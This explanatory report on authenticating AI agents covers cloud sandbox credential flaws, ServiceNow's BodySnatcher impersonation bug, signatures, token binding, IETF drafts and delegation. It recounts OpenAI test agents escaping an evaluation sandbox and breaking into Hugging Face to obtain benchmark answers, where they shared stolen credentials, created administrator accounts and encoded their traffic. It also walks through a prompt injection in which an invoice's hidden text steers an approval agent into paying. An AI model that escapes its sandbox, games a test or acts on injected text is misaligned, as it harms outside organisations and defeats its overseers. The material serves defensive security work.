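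The attack required input that an attacker could influence, a vulnerable version of the kit, and a sandbox to which the customer had attached a role. An agent's input is easy to influence, since the package name could come from a user, a web page the agent had read, or a file in somebody else's code repository. The customer chooses whether to attach a role. A sandbox without one has no AWS credentials to steal, and BeyondTrust recommends leaving the role out wherever the code doesn't need to call AWS.

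AWS needed two attempts to fix the function. AWS's *CVE-2026-12530* (2026) attributes the first flaw to an incomplete list of forbidden characters. Smith's *A Package Name Was All It Took* (2026) reports that AWS replaced the list in April with a rule about what a package name should look like, and that Garcia then found a harmful name that satisfied the rule. The July version makes the system treat any package name as plain text. AWS's bulletin on the second flaw, *CVE-2026-16796* (2026), advises customers who cannot upgrade against passing model-generated package names to the function. AWS scored both flaws 7.3 out of 10 on the older version of the standard severity scale and 8.4 on the newer one.

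No command escaped the sandbox, but this offered limited protection because the credentials stored there also worked outside it.

On 8 October, researchers at Zenity, which sells security software for agents, reported getting an agent's AWS credentials with one chat message. *AgentCorruption* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that anyone able to chat with a single publicly reachable AgentCore agent could obtain its credentials, which gave access to every AgentCore agent in the same account and region, including their source code, private conversations and stored keys. AWS does not regard this as a vulnerability, although Zenity says AWS has since narrowed the default role that allowed this access.

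### A token used from somewhere else

A thief who has copied a bearer token can use it from another machine. The receiving service checks the token's signature, expiry time and permissions, which are the same whoever presents it. The service also sees the caller's network address, but cloud programs change addresses so often that an unfamiliar one is weak evidence of theft. A sender-constrained token would prevent this, provided the thief could not also access the key it is bound to.

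Zero Hunt's *AI Agent Post-Exploitation Is Real* describes an attack that Sysdig, a cloud-security vendor, recorded on 10 May 2026. An intruder broke into a server running Marimo, a programming tool for data analysis, and took two cloud credentials from it. The intruder reused these credentials from eleven network addresses, fetched another key with them from AWS's secrets store, and finally copied a database. Sysdig believes that an AI agent carried out everything after the break-in.

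The whole sequence took less than an hour, and temporary cloud credentials commonly last an hour. Short lifetimes are the usual remedy for stolen tokens, but a one-hour limit protects less against automated attacks than it did when attackers worked by hand.

### An account matched by email address

Many companies connect a chat tool such as Slack to their internal systems, so an employee can order a laptop without logging in to another site. The internal system then has to identify which of its accounts belongs to the person in the chat. This is usually called account linking, and the simplest rule is to match email addresses.

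Knowing an email address doesn't prove that someone owns it, since colleagues and customers know it too. An internal system that identifies chat users by email address therefore relies on the chat tool to confirm that each user owns the address. An attacker who can pose as the chat tool can supply any address. If the address belongs to an employee, the internal system accepts the message as coming from a known integration and opens a session with that employee's permissions. Every later check passes because the employee is allowed to take the requested action.

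### BodySnatcher

ServiceNow, whose platform large organisations use for IT requests and other internal business, had both a shared secret and a weak linking rule in the same product. Aaron Costello of AppOmni found the combination in October 2025 and named it BodySnatcher. AppOmni sells security software for ServiceNow and recommends it at the end of its account, but the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) supports the central claim. Its entry, *CVE-2025-12420 Detail*, describes a flaw that could let someone who had not logged in impersonate another user and do anything that user was allowed to do.

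ServiceNow has a chatbot called Virtual Agent, which can receive messages from outside programs. The company added integrations so that other firms' AI agents could talk to agents on its platform. Each integration authenticated itself with a secret that never changed and was the same for every customer. The secret alone was not enough to get into anyone's account, because Virtual Agent still treated the sender as an unknown outsider. But the rule for linking senders to employees matched them by email address and asked for no second proof, so someone with the secret and an employee's email address could act as that employee.

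Anyone who had the secret and knew an employee's address could therefore hold a conversation as that employee, at any customer where the integrations were active. The attacker first impersonated a trusted integration, then impersonated the employee, because the system accepted whatever user identity the integration supplied. The customer's single sign-on and multi-factor authentication did not prevent this, because the attacker never logged in.

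Costello considers these two faults fairly minor on their own. Virtual Agent mostly follows fixed scripts, and the most he could do with it was send a human support worker a request that appeared to come from an administrator. He could not read the reply, which went to an address he didn't control. The flaw became critical because one of the scripts could start AI agents. Costello found that an agent only had to be switched on and called by a user with the right permissions, which an impersonated administrator has. Administrators had generally understood that an agent was reachable only after someone deployed it to a chat channel.

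ServiceNow also installed example agents with the product. One of them managed records and could create a record in any table. The platform stores both user accounts and role assignments as table records. In his demonstration, Costello posed as an administrator and had the agent create an account and give it the administrator role.

The agent asked for permission first, because its tool ran in a supervised mode that required the user to confirm each change. But the platform treated the attacker as the user, so the attacker could confirm the change without seeing the question. A human approval step offers no protection if the attacker has taken over the channel used for approval. The attacker would have found it much harder to answer a prompt on the real administrator's phone.

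ServiceNow rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10, which is critical; the NVD had not added its own score. ServiceNow classified it as "Execution with Unnecessary Privileges", which suggests that the main problem was an agent with too much power. AppOmni puts more weight on the linking rule and argues that requiring a second factor for linking would have stopped the attack at the impersonation stage. AppOmni's argument is stronger because a sound linking rule would have kept the attacker from reaching the agent at all. A less powerful agent would have reduced the damage, but the attacker would still have been impersonating the administrator.

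AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025, and ServiceNow fixed it on 30 October by replacing the secrets and removing the record-management agent. ServiceNow updated the systems it hosts, but customers who run their own copies had to install new versions. The NVD published its entry on 12 January 2026. At that time nobody had seen the flaw exploited, according to TechRadar's *ServiceNow patches critical security flaw which could allow user impersonation*. This is mildly reassuring at most, because an impostor's session would probably have looked like the administrator's own conversation in a customer's records.

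Customers can still build the same combination with a custom integration and a custom agent. AppOmni advises them to require a second factor for account linking, review agents before deployment and switch off unused agents. The last recommendation follows from this case, in which an attacker could use an agent that no one had deployed.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI models broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other organisations. OpenAI was testing the models on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well models find and exploit software flaws. The agents escaped the test environment and reached the internet through a vulnerability unknown to OpenAI. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions to the test, and broke in to get them.

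No outside attacker was steering these agents, so they were not compromised in the usual sense. Hugging Face had no way of knowing that when it announced the break-in on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), and it could not tell which model was responsible. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that its own models were behind the break-in.

Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), published on 27 July, gives a technical timeline. Its summary, reprinted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), reports about 17,600 recovered actions between 9 and 13 July. Some of the earliest took place on other companies' machines, where the agents prepared the attack. They entered Hugging Face through flaws in the software that processes uploaded datasets. According to OpenAI, they then took less than 13 hours to get from one dataset-processing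 worker to administrator-level access across several clusters, the groups of machines that run Hugging Face's services.

Most of that progress depended on credentials.

| Credential | Where the agents got it | What it opened |
|---|---|---|
| 14 users' access tokens | A public dataset in which somebody had left them exposed | Writing to the platform as those users |
| A dataset worker's production credential | The worker's own environment | Protected rows in a private dataset; further credentials for cloud storage |
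| The secret of a shared connector | A secret store that a worker's service account could read | Administrator-level access to internal clusters |
| A signing key | Production secrets | New, valid tokens, one of which downloaded a private file from a user's account |
| VPN credentials | Production systems | The internal network, and a way around the network barrier protecting source code |
| A key for the code repositories | Production systems | Private source code, and a proposed change that nobody merged |

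The connector was the most valuable find. A provisioning error had placed its account in a group with full control of the clusters, according to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary of Hugging Face's timeline by the Italian IT company noze. According to the same summary, the stolen secret granted full administrator access to several clusters, while OpenAI's report describes what the agents obtained at that point as an administrator-equivalent but read-only inventory. OpenAI's report also describes an agent creating a privileged workload in a connected cluster early on 12 July, soon after the theft of the secret.

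Worker machines also held temporary cloud credentials, which gave more access than first appeared. One agent, running on GPT-5.6 Sol, took a machine's credentials and could read only that machine and its workload, because the cluster rejected its wider requests. But noze describes the intruders using such credentials to request new tokens for other accounts, and OpenAI's report describes an agent gaining full control of a production machine in a similar way. Permission to request another account's token gives the holder as much access as the most powerful token they can obtain with it, though it may look harmless in a list of permissions.

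The agents also passed credentials to each other. The one that found the 14 users' tokens posted them to an improvised message board inside OpenAI's network, where agents in other test runs could get them. Another agent took a worker's credential from the board and used it to read ten protected rows of a dataset. A valid bearer token was enough for access, so this agent did not break into anything at Hugging Face.

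Once the agents had the signing key, they could issue their own tokens instead of stealing them, and every service that trusted the key would accept those tokens. In a similar incident inside OpenAI on 19 July, agents running on a different internal model came across signing-key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to make themselves administrators of the package store. OpenAI points out that they did not need to maintain hidden access, because they could generate a new credential whenever they wanted one. The owner has to replace the key to stop this, because revoking individual tokens does not prevent agents from issuing more.

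Hugging Face closed the flaws in its dataset processing, rebuilt the compromised machines, and revoked and replaced the affected credentials. It then began replacing other secrets as a precaution and advised users to renew their access tokens. It also tightened the rules on what may run in its clusters and, according to noze, stopped workloads from reaching the metadata service. OpenAI halted the evaluation, deleted 22 administrator accounts its models had created, and removed the package store from the research environment. The only customer content the agents reached at Hugging Face was five datasets, apparently connected with the test. The agents also downloaded four private code repositories, but Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and datasets.

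noze concludes that the defence failed on identities and not on code. That is about half right. The agents needed previously unknown flaws to get in, and with only the exposed user tokens they would have had the access of 14 ordinary users. But once they were inside, an overpowered connector, a readable signing key and a VPN key lying in a production system took them much further than the original flaws could have. All three were ordinary mistakes, and a human intruder could have used them too.

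The case is much poorer evidence of how a deployed agent behaves. OpenAI wanted to measure what the models could do, so it had reduced their tendency to refuse dangerous requests and switched off the classifiers that normally block risky cyber activity. The task was to exploit software, and most of the activity came from an internal research model that was trained for persistence and never meant for release. OpenAI says its production safeguards would have detected the behaviour as unsafe, but this is a company's judgement of its own product. A business can't estimate from this case how likely its purchasing agent is to look for other services' keys, but it does have a reason to find out what the agent would reach if it did.

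### What the logs record

A service can log only the account that a credential belongs to. In the purchasing example, the entry for order 4471 records that the approval agent authorized $9,400, just as it would for an honest approval. BeyondTrust warned in its September finding that an attacker using the sandbox's credentials could look like the customer's own application in AWS's logs.

Default log settings can make such an attack harder to trace. BeyondTrust's earlier study of AgentCore found that AWS's main audit log records when someone creates an agent, but not when someone later runs a command inside the agent's machine. Customers can switch on more detailed records, which add the caller, time, source address and target but still omit the command. AWS keeps the commands for ordinary agents in a separate log. Customers have to set up that log themselves for the code sandbox, and no log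 shows what happened inside a session in one of AgentCore's custom browsers. An investigator who relied on the default audit log might see a role reading an unusual file but find no record of how someone gained use of the role.

Several monitoring systems at Hugging Face detected signs of the attack, but according to noze, nobody combined their signals or raised their priority while it was under way. According to Hugging Face's disclosure, an AI-assisted system eventually connected them. The logs were hard to read afterwards because the agents had encoded much of their traffic. A simple search found only a quarter of the stolen secrets that investigators found after working out the encoding.

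The logs also did not show who the intruder was. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that their own agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials, which helped the companies recognise that they were investigating the same incident.

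On 19 July a monitoring tool had flagged identity-related requests that were unusual for the roles making them, which prompted OpenAI's search. This kind of alert works even when every credential is valid, because it compares an account's activity with its usual behaviour. But it also depends on someone taking it seriously. An alert on 27 June had already led OpenAI's responders to the test agents, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.

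Such comparisons would be more precise if each agent had its own identity, since it is hard to say what is normal for an account that twenty agents share. KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* reported in December 2026 that AWS had previewed identities for individual agents. With these, an investigator could see which agent's credential was used, but not who used it.

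Every approval in the payment service's log should match a tool call in the approval agent's runtime log. If the payment service has an approval for order 4471 and the runtime has no such call, somebody used the credential outside the agent. Comparing the logs fails when an attacker works through the approval agent itself, for example with an injected instruction, because the logs will then match. To catch that, the runtime also has to record what the model read before making the call. It should send those records to a system that the agent's credentials cannot open, so that an intruder who has those credentials cannot edit the evidence.

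## What cryptographic verification proves about an agent

To reject an impostor, the payment service needs evidence that the approval agent sent a particular message and that the agent is an approver. Digital signatures can provide the first kind of evidence. The approval agent computes a signature on the message with a private key, which it keeps secret. Anyone with the matching public key, which the agent can share freely, can check that the signature fits that exact message. If even one digit of the amount is changed, the check fails.

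A valid signature proves only that someone with the private key signed the message. A payment service that receives the message must still check which agent the key belongs to, what role that agent holds, whether the message was meant for this service, and whether it has been used before.

### A verified approval, step by step

Suppose the approval agent's model calls the approval tool for order 4471. The runtime writes a message containing the order number, the amount, the service the message is for (the audience), an expiry time, and an identifier it has never used before. It then signs the whole message with the agent's private key, which the model never handles. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft for an internet standard, forbids giving a language model any access to credentials, to guard against prompt injection.

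The payment service receives the message m, the signature s and the public key k. It pays only if all of these conditions hold:

1. verify(k, m, s) = true
2. owner(k) = a, for some registered agent a
3. holds(a, approver)
4. audience(m) = this payment service
5. the current time is before expiry(m)
6. the service has not seen identifier(m) before
7. may(approver, action(m))

Agents cannot edit the "owner" and "holds" records. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend a trusted registry that ties each agent's identity to its authorised roles. Services should refuse any key missing from the registry, and administrators should regularly compare the registry with the agents that are running.

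Instead of looking up a key's owner, a service can check a certificate, which is a statement signed by an authority the service already trusts that a public key belongs to a particular identity. The authority could also include the agent's role in the certificate, but then an agent that loses its role keeps the old certificate until it expires. If the role is kept in a registry that the service checks on each request, the change takes effect immediately.

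Each condition stops a different attack, and leaving one out has a specific cost.

| Missing part | What an attacker can then do |
|---|---|
| Signature over the request | Change $940 to $9,400 on the way to the payment service |
| Record of whose key it is | Generate a new key pair, present it as the approval agent's and sign with it |
| Record of who holds which role | Sign with the intake agent's genuine key and claim to be an approver |
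| Audience | Take an approval meant for a test copy of the payment service and present it to the real one |
| Expiry | Hold back an approval for months and deliver it after the company has cancelled the order |
| Unused identifier | Send a genuine approval twice |

The expiry time also keeps the list of used identifiers short, since the service can delete an identifier once its message has expired. If r messages arrive each second and each is valid for T seconds, the service has to store about rT identifiers. At fifty approvals a second, each valid for two minutes, that is 6,000 identifiers. A payment service that runs on several servers must share the list between them, or a copied message will work once on each. Alternatively, the service can send the caller a random number, called a nonce, and require it in the signed reply. This proves that the reply is recent but adds an extra exchange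 to every request.

### Getting the key to the right program

All of this assumes that the approval agent's runtime is the only program that has the agent's key. Somebody has to deliver the key when the runtime starts, but at that point the runtime has no credential to prove what it is. Developers often solve this by putting a permanent password in the runtime's settings, which an attacker can steal like any other long-lived secret.

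SPIFFE, a set of standards for identifying software, relies on workload attestation instead. Each program has an identifier that looks like a web address, such as spiffe://purchasing.example/approval-agent. SPIRE, the reference implementation of SPIFFE, decides which program may have which identifier. Its procedure, as *AI Identity* describes it, runs roughly as follows:

1. An administrator registers the properties a program must have to receive the identifier. These might be its user account on the machine, its service account in the cluster, or a digest of its container image, the package that holds its code.
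2. The program starts and asks a SPIRE process on the same machine for its identity, without presenting a password.
3. The SPIRE process gets the program's properties from the platform and compares them with the registered ones.
4. If they match, SPIRE issues a short-lived credential, usually a certificate with a new key, and replaces it before it expires.

Another program on the same machine can ask for the approval agent's identity, but SPIRE will find the wrong properties and refuse.

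This works well for conventional services, which are usually different programs. But the intake agent and the approval agent could run from the same container image and differ only in their system prompts and tools. If they also share a service account, SPIRE cannot distinguish them and will give both the same identity. To prevent this, the developers have to give each agent its own service account or some other difference the platform can observe. A tampered tool is harder to exclude, because if the registered properties describe the whole container, any process inside it can obtain the agent's credential.

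At a July 2026 meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, Karthik Rampalli described sub-agents that act with their orchestrator's credentials, so every request appears to come from the orchestrator. According to the minutes, another participant asked how the sub-agents could share a credential that requires proof of holding a key. One way is for a single runtime to run all the sub-agents and sign for each with the same key.

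The participants also disagreed about how to carry attestation evidence past a proxy, an intermediary that receives a request and passes it on. Tirumaleswar Reddy and Nathanael Ritz proposed putting the evidence in the request's headers. An objector said the evidence had to be tied to the encrypted session and pointed to a related known vulnerability. Reddy answered that a unique number ties the evidence to the request. The participants did not settle the matter at the meeting.

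SPIFFE is widely used, and *AI Identity* reports that the payments company Block runs it in production together with the newer standards discussed below. Most companies are much further behind. *AI Identity* cites a 2026 survey by Gravitee, which sells software for managing connections between programs, in which only 21.9% of organisations treated agents as principals in their own right. Another 45.6% ran them on shared keys, so checking the second condition above would give no useful answer for those agents.

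### Tying a token to a key

Many existing services check a token rather than a signature on each message. Two internet standards make such a token sender-constrained by including a fingerprint of the holder's key or certificate in it. The service can then require the sender to prove that it holds the key as well as present the token.

The standard called RFC 8705 uses mutual TLS. TLS is the protocol that encrypts most web traffic, and normally only the server presents a certificate. Under mutual TLS the caller presents one too, and proves that it has the matching private key by signing part of the opening exchange. The identity provider stores a hash of the caller's certificate in the token. (A hash is a short value computed from a longer text, and nobody can feasibly find a second text with the same value.) The service accepts the token only if

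hash(certificate on this connection) = hash stored in the token.

A thief can copy the token but has to open the connection with a different certificate, so the values differ.

The method is less reliable when a proxy sits between the agent and the service. Kasselman and colleagues point out that gateways and load balancers often end one encrypted connection and start another, so the payment service receives the proxy's certificate instead of the agent's. The proxy can copy the agent's certificate into a header, but then the service again relies on a header that an agent inside the network may be able to write itself.

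Mutual TLS does not provide non-repudiation, the assurance that a sender cannot later deny having sent a message. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend it for all calls between agents and services "to ensure non-repudiation", which is good advice but for other reasons. After the opening exchange, both ends protect the traffic with keys they share, so if an agent is said to have sent a disputed payment request, the payment service could have written the request itself. An auditor needs a signature over the request that only the agent's key could have produced.

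With DPoP, defined in RFC 9449, the agent creates a key pair, and the identity provider puts a fingerprint of the public key in the token. With each request, the agent sends the token and a small proof signed with the private key. The proof contains the request's method (such as "read" or "submit"), its web address, the time and a unique identifier. A token copied from a log is useless without the private key. Because DPoP works above the encrypted connection, the proof can pass through a proxy intact. But the proof does not cover the body of the request, where the payment service would find the amount.

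Kasselman and colleagues describe another option, HTTP Message Signatures, in which the sender chooses which parts of the request to sign. They warn that the component for the request's target usually covers only the path and query, not the host or method. A signature over that component alone verifies correctly but protects very little. The version now being drafted at the IETF therefore also requires signing the method and a digest of the body.

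| Mechanism | What the agent's key signs | Works through a proxy that decrypts traffic | Protects the amount in the body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token bound by mutual TLS | The opening of the connection | No | Only as far as the connection reaches |
| DPoP | Method, address, time and identifier | Yes, if the service can match the original address | No |
| HTTP Message Signatures | The parts the sender selects | Yes, if the proxy leaves those parts alone | Yes, if the sender signs a digest of the body |

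### Signed descriptions and decentralized identifiers

These mechanisms either long predate the current interest in agents or apply to any software. Other proposals are specifically for agents, especially those from different organisations with no shared administrator.

Google's Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol lets an agent publish an Agent Card at a standard web address. The card lists the agent's name, its skills, where to reach it and how callers should authenticate, and the publisher may sign it. A valid signature shows that whoever holds the publisher's key issued the card and that nobody has altered it since. It doesn't show that the card is true, because the operator writes the card and, as *AI Identity* notes, no third party vouches for its contents. An agent can therefore exaggerate its skills under its own verified name to attract work. *AgentDID* (Xu, Liu et al., 2026) cites an analysis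 by the security company Trustwave that describes such an attack on A2A.

Xu and colleagues want agents to prove who they are without a central identity provider. They use decentralized identifiers, whose owners generate their own keys and publish the public ones in a shared registry. In this case the registry is on the Ethereum blockchain. Each agent has two key pairs. Its human or corporate controller keeps an administrative key, which can change the registry entry, and the agent uses an operational key for daily work. A thief who takes the operational key can act as the agent but can't lock the controller out.

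Issuers then sign credentials about the agent, for example about its model or benchmark score. When two agents meet, the verifying agent sends a nonce. The other agent returns its credentials and the nonce, signed with its operational key. The verifier looks up the public key in the registry and checks the signature and the nonce. It also checks that each credential comes from an issuer it trusts, has a valid signature from that issuer, is about this agent, and has not expired.

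The agents may then test each other's current condition. In one test, the verifier sets a small task, such as summarising a text and computing its hash with a tool. In another, both agents hash their conversation and compare the results to check whether either has lost part of it.

The paper's main theorem states that an attacker who controls the network and any number of agents has only a negligible chance of making an honest verifier accept a false identity or a false state. The theorem assumes unforgeable signatures, sound credentials, a secure watermark for recognising a model's output, and a hash function for which nobody can find two inputs with the same result. The proof also depends on the registry returning the right key, and the system's model assumes honest issuers.

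The argument about identity is convincing. An impostor without the operational key would have to forge a signature, obtain a false credential or corrupt the registry, and the assumptions exclude all three. The argument about state is weaker. Xu and colleagues reason that an agent could report a false conversation hash only by forging a signature or finding two conversations with the same hash. But the attacker in the theorem can control agents, and a controlled agent can sign any hash with its own key. The assumption about signatures therefore doesn't stop an attacker who has kept a copy of the conversation from computing the expected hash and having the agent sign it, whatever the model's context now contains.

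Xu and colleagues also timed 100 registrations on an Ethereum test network, which took 15.37 seconds each on average. Each would have cost $0.88 at the main network's average prices over the preceding year. Authentication took about 6.5 seconds, mostly spent waiting for the blockchain. The full protocol with both tests took about 13.5 seconds, and this hardly changed between one pair of agents and fifty pairs working at once. A purchasing system could wait for authentication before a $9,400 payment, but an agent that makes hundreds of small tool calls could not wait that long before each one. It would have to authenticate once and reuse the result.

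### Existing workload identity or something new

Kasselman and colleagues instead define an agent as a workload (a running program) that repeatedly queries a language model and uses tools. Workloads already have ways to get an identity. The draft adds no protocol of its own but combines SPIFFE, the OAuth family of standards for granting access, and the work of the IETF's workload identity group, WIMSE. It requires a unique identifier for each agent and credentials tied to a cryptographic key, and it calls fixed API keys an antipattern.

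Pieter Kasselman gave the reasons for reusing existing standards at a June meeting recorded in IETF's *WIMSE Interim* (2026). He argued that AI is software, but the excitement around it makes everything about it seem new, which leads people to invent "AI" protocols for solved problems. According to the draft, such protocols would be incompatible and would repeat existing work. Another argument for reuse is security, since engineers have spent years finding mistakes in the older standards and would have to start again with a new protocol. The draft's editors work for Defakto Security, AWS, Zscaler, Ping Identity, OpenAI and Okta, several of which sell products that use these standards.

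Critics at the IETF meetings mostly objected to the definition and the lack of detail. Yaron Sheffer, who supported the work, said the draft felt "like shopping list of standards" and did not explain clearly how WIMSE and OAuth fit together. In July one participant opposed it for mixing up definitions, and another doubted that every agent is a workload, because a program with only a client name and a password might not be one in any useful sense.

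The first version of the draft dates from March 2026. By September the WIMSE group had adopted the work of Kasselman and colleagues and replaced their draft with its own, draft-ietf-wimse-aims, which is still a work in progress and not a standard. In July, according to the IETF minutes, the group was still finishing the credential and proof formats that the draft relies on. When *AI Identity* appeared in April, the draft's section on security considerations contained only the words "TODO Security". In the July version, that section mainly refers readers to the security sections of the other standards. It does not analyse what an attacker could do by steering an agent, although the draft's rule about keeping credentials away from the model shows that the editors had such an attacker in mind.

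The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. Its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on agent identity in February 2026. *AI Identity* says it covers five areas: authentication, authorization, non-repudiation, controls on prompt injection, and governance. The concept paper gives no instructions for building anything. *AI Identity* also reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation began an initiative in the same month to turn these areas into common standards. Including prompt injection was sensible because a sound identity system does not prevent it.

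People who want a new kind of identity for agents make two arguments. First, *Who is the 'I' in AI?* argues that central registration suits a single organisation but not agents that people copy and delete at machine speed, across platforms that distrust one another. Second, workload identity systems such as SPIFFE identify the running container, but not the model inside it or how that model behaves. The paper therefore proposes four layers: a fingerprint of the model, a fingerprint of its behaviour over time, a decentralized identifier, and a signed link to a responsible human.

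The argument about registries is somewhat persuasive between organisations but much less so within one, because a company that runs both of its purchasing agents can also run their registry. Decentralized identifiers also reduce the need for trust less than "trustless" in *AgentDID*'s subtitle suggests, since each verifier still keeps a list of issuers it trusts. *AI Identity* argues more broadly that somebody has to govern the registries, trust rules and revocation lists, whatever the underlying technology.

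A fingerprint of a model's weights would help detect an operator who secretly substitutes a cheaper or malicious model. It can't detect prompt injection, which doesn't change the weights. It is also hard to check when a supplier runs the model on its own machines, because the customer can't see the weights. A behavioural fingerprint could in principle catch a hijacked agent, but it needs enough actions to establish a change, and a single fraudulent payment would probably not be enough.

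For most companies, then, reuse is the better starting point because it gives each agent its own identity with technology that already works, and it leaves room for additions. *Workload Authorization Grant*, by Carleton of Anthropic (August 2026), builds on the IETF framework for platforms that host many agents per customer, and gives each agent an identifier that the platform never reassigns. *AAuth Protocol* (Hardt, 2026) instead defines a new protocol for agents that ask services for access. If services adopt both approaches, developers will have to support both, which is the fragmentation Kasselman and colleagues warned about.

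### Four attackers

Suppose the company builds the full scheme. SPIRE delivers the approval agent its own key, the registry links that key to the agent and the agent to the approver role, and the payment service checks all seven conditions. Four attackers each want the service to pay $9,400 for order 4471.

An attacker who knows only the approval agent's name can put that name in a message, as the compromised intake agent did, but cannot sign the message with the approval agent's key. If the attacker signs with another key, the registry returns a different owner or none. This holds as long as the attacker cannot edit the registry or obtain certificates from its authority, and the service requires a signature on every message. During a migration, developers are tempted to accept unsigned messages from agents they haven't upgraded yet, but doing so lets an attacker impersonate the approval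 agent by leaving out the signature.

A thief with a copy of the approval agent's token also fails, because the token contains the fingerprint of a key the thief doesn't have. This works only if the identity provider binds its tokens to keys and the payment service checks the binding. Using SPIFFE doesn't guarantee binding, since one of its three credential formats is an ordinary bearer token. The protection also fails if the thief has copied the key. A thief who found the token in a log probably doesn't have the key, but one who was reading files on the agent's own machine probably does. Special hardware can hold the key so that no program can copy it out. An intruder may still be able to get signatures from the hardware, but only while they have access to the machine.

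An attacker who records a complete signed approval can send it again, and the signature will still be valid. The payment service rejects the copy because it has already seen the identifier or because the message has expired. Another service rejects it because it isn't the message's intended audience. These checks require all the service's servers to share one list of identifiers and keep reasonably accurate clocks. An attacker who can delay traffic has one option left, which is to hold the original message and deliver it shortly before it expires, so that the order is paid once, a little late. This matters only if somebody cancelled the order in the meantime, so the payment service should also check the order's current status.

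The remaining attacker has no key or token, and writes a convincing invoice containing hidden text. The intake agent passes that text into a draft order, and the approval agent's model reads the draft and calls the approval tool. The runtime fills in the correct audience, a new identifier and an expiry time two minutes away, then signs the message. The payment service verifies that the signature is valid, the key belongs to the approval agent, that agent is an approver, the message is fresh and addressed to the service, and $9,400 is below the $10,000 ceiling, so it pays the invoice.

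Stronger keys, shorter expiry times and a blockchain would not change the result, because nobody forged a signature. The company is still better off than before, when anyone who could send the payment service a message could get paid. Now an attacker has to steer one particular agent, the $10,000 ceiling still applies, and administrators can stop that agent by revoking a single key. Investigators can also tell from the signed message whose runtime to examine.

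### What a valid credential leaves open

*AI Identity* treats the steered agent as one example of a general problem, which is that current methods authenticate the container of an agent's identity and not its content. The survey finds the same gap in much stronger technology, such as a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that can prove to an outsider which code it has loaded. The environment will still run an agent whose model has just read an injected instruction, because the operator's approved code has not changed.

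The survey calls the inability to verify intent the most fundamental gap in agent identity, and asks whether cryptography could ever close it. Closing it may be too much to expect of identity systems. Companies do not expect an employee's badge to prove that the employee is honest or has not been tricked over the phone. They guard against those risks with spending limits, second signatures and checks of invoices against deliveries. A payment service can apply similar controls to agents without knowing their intentions.

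However, a second signature helps only if it is known to come from a second signer, and a credential doesn't establish that either. An operator can run hundreds of copies of one agent under the same identity. Suppose the company requires two approvals for any order above $5,000. If the payment service counts keys, two copies of the approval agent can satisfy the rule, because SPIRE may give each copy its own key under the same identifier. The service should count registered identities instead. Even then, two agents built on the same model may accept the same fraudulent invoice. *AI Identity* notes that tying a credential to one protected processor makes copying harder but does not rule out copies on other machines.

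A credential also does not show that an agent still behaves as it did when somebody assessed it. The same model can act differently with another system prompt or a longer memory, and a supplier may update the model without changing its name. Whether attestation detects such a change depends on where the changed component is stored. If the system prompt is in the container image, editing it changes the image's digest, and SPIRE will refuse the new version until an administrator registers it. If the runtime loads the prompt from a database, anyone who can write to that database can give the approval agent new instructions while its identity remains valid.

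*AI Identity* suggests feeding signs of abnormal behaviour into the credential check, so that an agent that appears hijacked loses its access. A standard called the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile already supports part of this by letting an identity provider notify services as soon as it withdraws an agent's access, so they don't have to wait for a token to expire. Kasselman and colleagues say that services must then stop relying on cached permissions. But somebody first has to notice that the approval agent is behaving abnormally, and a $9,400 order from a vendor on file looks routine.

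## Passing limited authority from one agent to another

Suppose the intake agent also takes orders from employees. Dana works in the warehouse and is allowed to spend the warehouse's budget. She orders $6,200 of laptops and tells the intake agent to charge them to the research department. The intake agent drafts the order. The approval agent can approve orders against any department's budget, so it approves this one. The payment service checks the approval agent's signature and role, then pays. Dana has spent money she had no permission to spend, without compromising either agent.

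The approval agent is a confused deputy here. Siu and colleagues, in their March 2026 framework, define the failure with a set of permissions R, which lists pairs of who may access what. An agent becomes a confused deputy when it accesses a target for which

(user, target) ∉ R and (agent, target) ∈ R,

where the user is the authenticated person who started the task. In their example, an employee without access to the HR database asks an agent for everyone's salary, and the agent fetches the figures with its own administrative access. In the purchasing example, the user is Dana, the agent is the approval agent, and the target is the research budget.

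The result depends on what counts as the target. If the target is the power to approve orders, the condition holds for every order the approval agent approves, including the proper ones, because employees can never approve their own orders. The condition therefore holds wherever an agent adds authority that the requester lacks, and someone still has to decide which of those additions the company wants. In Dana's case, the company wanted the agent to add its approval but not access to another department's money.

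The condition also applies only to authenticated users. If a stranger makes the same request by email, Siu and colleagues classify the attack as indirect prompt injection.

To refuse Dana's order, the payment service needs information showing that she made the original request and how much she may spend. A signed approval from the approval agent doesn't include either fact.

### Exchanging one token for another

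Token exchange, the standard by Jones and colleagues, can carry the requester's identity from one agent to the next. An agent sends the company's authorization server a subject token, which identifies the party it is acting for, and optionally an actor token, which identifies the agent itself. The agent can also name the service it wants to call and the permissions it wants there (the scope). The server validates the tokens, applies the company's policy and returns a new token.

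For Dana's order, the intake agent exchanges her login token for one it can use with the approval agent. The approval agent then exchanges that token for one addressed to the payment service. The final token has Dana as its subject and the approval agent as its actor, with the intake agent nested inside the actor entry as an earlier actor. The payment service can look up Dana's permissions and refuse the request because they don't include the research budget.

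The nested entries only record earlier actors. The standard requires services to base access decisions on the token's main contents and the current actor. If the company discovers that the intake agent is compromised, a payment service that follows the standard can't reject a token just because that agent appears in its history, so the authorization server has to stop issuing such tokens. The server can also restrict who acts for the subject, because a subject token may include a "may act" entry naming the allowed party.

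An agent that sends only the subject token impersonates the subject. If the intake agent creates draft orders with a token that names only Dana, the logs don't clearly show that the agent acted, and the order system can't apply limits meant for the agent or block it while leaving Dana's account working. One advantage of impersonation here is that the agent gets no permissions beyond Dana's, so it can't give her access she doesn't already have.

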